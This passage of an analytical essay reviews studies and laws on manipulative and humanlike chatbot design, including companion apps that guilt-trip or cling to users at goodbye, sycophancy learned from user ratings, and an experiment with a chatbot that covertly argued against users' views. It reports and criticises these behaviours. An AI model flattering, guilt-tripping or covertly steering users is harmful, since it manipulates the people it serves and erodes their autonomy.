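Users may struggle to protect themselves from these tactics because some are hard to recognise. Shi and colleagues showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with one manipulative and one neutral chatbot reply. Participants readily objected to false claims of authority, sexualised role-play, commercial bias and nosy questions. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or took them for normal chatbot behaviour. Most resisted the manipulation they recognised, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred it because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining.

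With 34 participants, the study is too small to give reliable rates. Participants saw a neutral reply beside the manipulative one, which should have made the manipulation easier to spot than it would be at home. They still missed the milder kinds, which suggests that people using chatbots on their own would miss them too.

De Freitas and colleagues found something similar in a final experiment, in which 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary app. The pleading line raised people's ratings of how much they wanted to stop using the app from 46 to 70 on a 100-point scale. The "one more thing" line, which had kept people longest, had no such effect. Companies may lose customers by making companions clingy, but they have little commercial reason to drop the subtler trick.

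### Judging by effect instead of intent

Older definitions of dark patterns usually require intent on the designer's part. One that Shi and colleagues quote covers interfaces whose designers "knowingly confuse users". Joshi and colleagues drop this condition and take the user's perspective, as do Shi and colleagues. Chatbot developers don't write each reply, and a model can produce a manipulative one that they never wanted and may have tried to prevent. Outsiders can seldom find out whether the developers intended the manipulation, and the user is in the same position either way.

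A definition that required intent would exclude sycophancy, perhaps the most important pattern on the list. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so the models learn to agree, even if no designer wants them to flatter users.

Companies can still avoid patterns they didn't intend. Joshi and colleagues argue that differences between platforms point to design choices. The goodbye study supports this, because Flourish never guilt-tripped in 200 tries, and it should have at least once if guilt-tripping were inherent to language models. This doesn't prove that the other companies meant to do it. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) suggests that humanlike cues have become so normal that designers may not see them as an ethical problem. Intent still matters for blame, but a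 company that learns of a pattern and keeps it can no longer call it an accident.

Joshi and colleagues define dark patterns more broadly than the law does. As they describe it, the law covers unfair or deceptive commercial practices that get people to hand over something of value, such as money or data. Their own definition also includes psychological harm that builds up slowly and may never involve a purchase. Courts might therefore allow a companion chatbot to make someone feel guilty every night, even if designers consider this a dark pattern. De Freitas and colleagues are more hopeful about the law because they think manipulative farewells fit the US Federal Trade Commission's description of dark patterns, which includes "impairing consumer autonomy".

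However, judging a design by its effect requires measuring that effect, and Joshi and colleagues offer no measurement for most of the 37 patterns. Instead, they often judge a design by the effect it seems likely to have. For example, they criticise a ChatGPT pop-up that suggests a break, because "Keep chatting" appears on a large black button while the way out is small text reading "This was helpful". This does look like a nudge to stay, but the pop-up may still lead more people to stop chatting than no pop-up at all, and only a comparison could settle that.

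### Helpful questions and requested role-play

Follow-up questions are harder to classify as a dark pattern. When the researchers asked ChatGPT and Claude about furniture for a feng shui style, both asked for the room's dimensions, the furniture already there and the budget. Joshi and colleagues list this under "privacy Zuckering", the practice of getting people to share more than they meant to, but any competent interior designer would ask the same questions.

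They admit that such questions can be helpful, but they worry about persistent questions from a chatbot built to maximise engagement, citing Luria's 2025 article with Amy Winecoff. This makes the judgment depend on purpose again, since the same question would be harmless from one company and dark from another. It would be better to ask whether the question improves the answer. Asking for the room's dimensions does, while offering to reveal one more interesting fact that the chatbot could have included in the first place does not.

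Role-play raises a different difficulty, because the user has asked for the pretence. Joshi and colleagues mostly object to playacting as a default, which leaves people free to choose it. But they rule out playing on people's emotions altogether, even though many fictional characters do this and a user who picks a jealous vampire presumably wants some jealousy.

De Freitas and colleagues chose popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and one of the tactics they recorded has the companion grab the user's arm and refuse to let go. Such a reply could be manipulation or a scene the user came for, and the researchers counted both toward the 37.4%. This objection has limits, since Replika offers a single companion instead of a cast of characters and still reached 31%. A user may also want a possessive character without wanting to be unable to leave. A fair test would check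 whether the companion drops the act after a second goodbye, but the app test stopped at the first reply.

### A test of covert persuasion

Much of the concern about dark patterns rests on the idea that influence works best when people don't notice it, and that small nudges add up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a similar idea by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

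Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

That should lower confidence that a chatbot can slowly steer people without their noticing, but it only partly tests dark patterns. The covert chatbot could act only when an economic policy came up, which is presumably rare in most people's conversations, whereas a companion chatbot can try to keep someone talking every time they say goodbye. Changing a political view is also different from getting someone to stay another minute or share a secret, which people may do without changing their minds about anything.

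The methods also differ. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to bypass their reasoning. The covert chatbot hid its purpose but still relied on arguments, whereas a companion that claims to be hurt gives its user no argument to reject. The chatbot in the experiment also challenged what people already believed, while a sycophantic one reinforces their existing leanings. None of the three groups spent eight weeks with a chatbot designed to agree with them.

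## Clear roles and less humanlike chatbots

Luria has proposed three remedies for the harms she attributes to humanlike chatbots. In 2023 she wanted each chatbot to have a clear job. In 2025 she wanted chatbots to stop seeming to have a personality, and in 2026 she and her co-authors wanted users to decide how social a chatbot should be. A chatbot could follow one of these proposals without following another.

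### From roles to user control

Luria told Hendrix in 2023 that people in a conversation nearly always have a social role. Two people recording a podcast know roughly what the other will talk about, and if one said something far outside that, the conversation would probably stop. ChatGPT had no such role, so people could ask it for facts and then for its view of the world. Luria thought this left users without clear expectations. It also made safety harder for designers, who couldn't say what a normal conversation with their product should contain. They blocked some topics, such as instructions for self-harm, but people found ways around the blocks.

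People who wanted holiday advice from an earlier version of ChatGPT had sometimes told it to pretend to be a travel agent in a play. GPT-4 introduced a separate system field for such instructions, and Luria wanted OpenAI to build on it as a modest first step. Her example was BloombergGPT, which Bloomberg built for financial work. She told Hendrix that Bloomberg had trained it only on financial data, but about half of the training text was general. She thought companies could loosen the roles later, once they knew more about the effects.

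In the 2025 essay, Luria also asks for "non-anthropomorphic conversational AI", which would still use ordinary language but wouldn't suggest that it had feelings or a life of its own. She takes the idea from robotics, where some researchers build robots that don't look human so that people see them as tools and have a better idea of what they can do. She admits that designing such chatbots won't be easy. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) provides some of the groundwork. For that study, researchers showed people chatbot replies and asked them to rewrite the humanlike ones to sound less human.

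A defined role doesn't make a chatbot less humanlike and may make it more so, since most of the roles we know are human ones. In *Walkthrough of Anthropomorphic Features in AI Assistant Tools*, Maeda (2025) gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot role-play prompts based on everyday uses. The chatbots responded with subjective language and a sympathetic tone, and emotional cues in the prompts increased both. A Replika girlfriend also has a clear role. Unlike the 2023 proposal, the 2025 one covers such cases.

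In the 2026 report, Joshi and colleagues leave more of the decision to users. They want people to be able to choose a chatbot's social style and to see examples of what each choice would mean. They also say that chatbots should not, by default, respond to a goodbye by making the user feel guilty or feigning distress, and that companies should publish independent measurements of how sycophantic their models are.

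They are inconsistent, however, about the default settings for new users. In the summary, they say companies should "set roleplay or simulated emotion as an opt-in". In the detailed recommendations, they ask only for an option without the social and emotional layers, "possibly set as the default", and for an easy way to opt out of simulated emotion. The difference matters because many people never change their settings, which is why the report lists "bad defaults" as a dark pattern. The summary is closer to what Luria asked for in 2025.

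### One message, three replies

Suppose a user writes, "I've had an awful week and I feel completely alone." The following replies are invented, to show what each proposal would change:

- A humanlike reply: "Oh no, I'm so sorry. I've had weeks like that too. I was hoping you'd write, because I love our talks. Tell me everything!"
- A reply from a chatbot whose role is to tutor students: "That sounds like a hard week. I only help with coursework, so a friend or the student counselling service would be better for this. If deadlines are part of the problem, we can plan next week together."
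- A non-anthropomorphic reply: "A bad week is even harder with nobody to share it with. Is there someone you could ring tonight, even for ten minutes? If it would help to go over what happened first, you can do that here."

| Proposal | Humanlike reply | Tutor's reply | Non-anthropomorphic reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined role (2023) | Only from a chatbot whose role is companion | Yes | Yes, if the role covers personal problems |
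| Less humanlike by default (2025) | Only if the user asks for that style | Yes | Yes |
| User control (2026) | Only after opting in, according to the summary; possibly from the start, according to the detailed recommendations | Yes | Yes |

The tutor is honest about its limits but does the least for someone who is lonely at eleven at night. The third reply is kind without claiming to have had bad weeks or telling the user "I also feel that way sometimes", the example in Luria's essay.

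### Would companies accept roles?

Hendrix told Luria that her proposal sounded reasonable but was "totally counter" to what OpenAI and its competitors wanted, a general platform that anyone could use for anything. Luria replied that even people who dream of an AI that can do everything usually have a role in mind. Her example was Jarvis, the AI in the Iron Man films, a helpful assistant with a recognisable range of behaviour. She said OpenAI could let people use its models in all sorts of ways and still give those uses more structure.

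This is a weak answer for ChatGPT itself. "Helpful assistant" is such a broad role that it rules out almost nothing, not even the personal questions Roose asked Bing. A narrower role would annoy people who want help with both a spreadsheet and a divorce. The proposal suits businesses that build single-purpose products on somebody else's model, and Luria partly had these in mind. She also acknowledged that the idea was unfinished. When Hendrix asked what she would do first if OpenAI put her in charge of interaction design, she said, "Research. It's not a solved question."

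### Do plainer chatbots help less?

Another worry about the 2025 proposal is that people may get less comfort from a plainer chatbot. In the experiment with Jessie described earlier, loneliness fell about four times as much with the caring companion as with the formal assistant. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) notes that an empathetic, non-judgmental tone is among the things people value most when they turn to a chatbot for emotional support.

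The best evidence on this question comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. The trait was "relationship-seeking", which covered humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. They made five versions of Meta's Llama model, from cold and formal (−1) through the unaltered model (0) to very warm and sociable (+1). They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

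On 100-point scales, people found the warmer versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the colder ones, but no more helpful. The gap in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones more. Warmth slightly improved people's mood after each chat, but after a month it had made no measurable difference to their emotional health, loneliness or social connections.

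The warmer versions did make people more attached. People who had them were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in future. Some people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one.

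These results support Luria's view that a plainer chatbot can be just as useful and that people don't need long to get used to it. But they also count against her stronger warnings, since a month of daily chats with a warm chatbot did no measurable harm to the average person's well-being. And among people who chose to say goodbye to their chatbot at the end of the study, 15.8% of those with the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

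Attachment was strongest at a moderate setting, +0.5, and weaker at +1, where the chatbot seemed to put people off. A company that toned down a gushing chatbot only a little might make its users more attached. The typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.28 on this scale, so making most chatbots less warm should reduce attachment.

The experiment still doesn't test the chatbot Luria describes. The steering vector changed kindness and false claims of experience together, and Jessie and the formal assistant also differed in both. A good test would give one group a kind chatbot that claims to have feelings and another group an equally kind chatbot that doesn't.

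*CompanionSim* (2026) comes closer to separating them because it examines the effects of individual behaviours. When a chatbot claimed to have a relationship with the user, people liked it less, trusted it less and even found it less humanlike. If that holds outside the study, companies could drop such claims without losing much goodwill. However, a chatbot also became less likeable when it said it was an AI, so people may dislike being reminded either of a relationship or that they are talking to an AI.

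Kindness may make chatbots more sycophantic. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), which linked warmth to sycophancy, defined warmth largely as caring language, reassurance and validation of people's feelings. Luria's proposal would allow all of these, so the public sycophancy measures in the 2026 report would also be needed.

There is some evidence that sycophancy does harm. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin describes experiments published in *Science* in which people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. Tappin objects that the harm depends on what people would have done otherwise. Someone without a chatbot might have complained to a friend who also took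 their side.

### How much of the human impression can designers remove?

A chatbot can seem human even when it doesn't claim to be. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes. They told participants it was a chatbot and instructed it not to pretend to be human or claim human characteristics. Almost 68% of participants still found it at least somewhat humanlike, and 75% rated it as at least somewhat conscious.

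When the researchers asked what had made a chatbot seem human or not, 32% of people mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well it understood their point of view and 23% the speed of its replies. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Luria could ask companies to change the speed of replies, but no company will make its chatbot worse at following a conversation. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026) similarly suggests that, for children, conversational ability alone may be enough to make a chatbot seem human, in which case a robot face or a machine-like screen would do little to prevent it.

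In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied the chatbot's design for 2,400 people in six countries. The most humanlike version had a name, a human emoji, an informal tone, varying response times and a warm, empathetic manner. People rated it only 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than the plainest version. The effect was clear in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan, and the humanlike design did not raise trust everywhere. The researchers conclude that applying one rule worldwide would be a mistake. However, the participants' conversations with the chatbot avoided sensitive subjects, so the study provides little evidence about attachment.

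Small humanlike touches affect some people. Luria complains in the essay about chatbots that appear to "pause in thought", and for *Watching AI Think* (2026), researchers tested chatbots that displayed their thinking before they replied. One participant said the pause "made the conversation feel more real and human". Others found an emotionally supportive display "patronizing" or "weird". In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, a humanlike introduction alone led people to reveal slightly more about themselves, even when they knew they were talking to a machine.

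Companies may also struggle to remove humanlike behaviour they didn't design. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) gives the example of vivid descriptions of experience, which models may have picked up from human writing. A company can quickly switch off a typing indicator, but it would have to train a model not to produce such descriptions and keep checking that they hadn't come back.

### Is disclosure enough?

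Luria thinks nearly all chatbot users already know they are talking to a machine. She told Karpas that bills relying on disclosure, which some people think would be enough, miss "how the consumer thinks about AI products".

An experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) supports her. In it, 1,500 British adults talked briefly with a chatbot that tried to change their minds about a policy issue. People who saw a prominent notice that it was an AI moved 13.1 points towards the chatbot's position, about as far as people who saw no notice, and felt just as warmly towards it. But when the notice also revealed the chatbot's persuasive aim and its instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

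So disclosure can work when people learn something new from it. The maker of a companion app could, for example, tell users that it had tuned the app to keep them talking. The experiment doesn't show whether that would weaken an attachment, because it tested political persuasion in a single conversation. Joshi and colleagues similarly ask companies to say clearly that a chatbot's emotions are fictional.

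Accounts from teenagers in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) show that knowing a chatbot is not a person may not help much. One user reported "a panic attack after waking up and finding the site unavailable". This user had not mistaken the chatbot for a person, since they called it "the site".

Linnea Laestadius, who studies public health, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media, argue in an opinion paper that regular reminders could deepen the distress of people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They don't reject all reminders, and Michigan State University (2026) reports that they want research into the best wording and into how reminders affect emotional dependence. Their argument is about what might happen, and the policy experiment found no sign that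 a single notice changed how people felt about the chatbot.

Luria's answer is right about most users, but it leaves out the few who mistake a chatbot for a person, such as the man in the Reuters report. A rule requiring chatbots to disclose that they are machines might have saved him, though it would do nothing for the average user.

### Products and laws in late 2026

Companies have come closer to the proposal for user control than to the other two. OpenAI offers settings for ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm, and Kirk and colleagues note that major providers have begun to let users choose between friendly and more professional or robotic tones. But users have to find these settings themselves, and chatbots' usual manner has been moving away from what Luria wants. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost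 one point a year on a ten-point scale.

Giving users a choice may also have side effects. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), researchers let people adjust a chatbot's personality and found that they trusted automation more afterwards. The researchers suggest this was partly because the chatbot seemed to have emotional qualities. The study only compared trust before and after, so the conversation itself may have raised it. Still, people who design their own companion could easily become more attached to it.

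Disclosure is the most common legal requirement. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. In the United States, 16 states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science. Congress had passed none, although the House had approved a bill that would require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human and to remind minors to take breaks.

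New York and California passed the first two state laws on companion chatbots in 2025. New York's requires operators to remind users that they aren't talking to a human, and to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. California's, SB 243, requires operators to disclose that a chatbot isn't human if a user could otherwise be misled, and to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. For users known to be minors, it also requires a reminder every three hours and bans sexually explicit material. Both laws limit what a chatbot may say in dangerous situations, but neither requires it to seem less human.

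Several states have since modelled bills on SB 243. Many go beyond disclosure and limit manipulative design and unpredictable rewards for minors, so Luria's criticism doesn't apply to everything in them. But JCOTS does not list a less humanlike default among the usual provisions. The laws also tend to exempt many products, such as customer service chatbots and smart speakers.

JCOTS recommends that Virginia go further. One of its policy options would require a default model that avoids humanlike features such as personal pronouns and imitation empathy, with romantic or other intimate versions available only to people who create an account. The report cites Joshi and colleagues' work. This option is similar to Luria's 2025 proposal but stricter. The invented tutor above would break the rule by saying "I only help with coursework", because the sentence uses "I".

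JCOTS concedes there is little evidence yet that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, but it recommends acting anyway because lawmakers waited too long to regulate social media. Design rules may also face a constitutional challenge. Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects what chatbots write or users' right to read it, and a state law barring chatbots from simulating affection by default could prompt them to rule.
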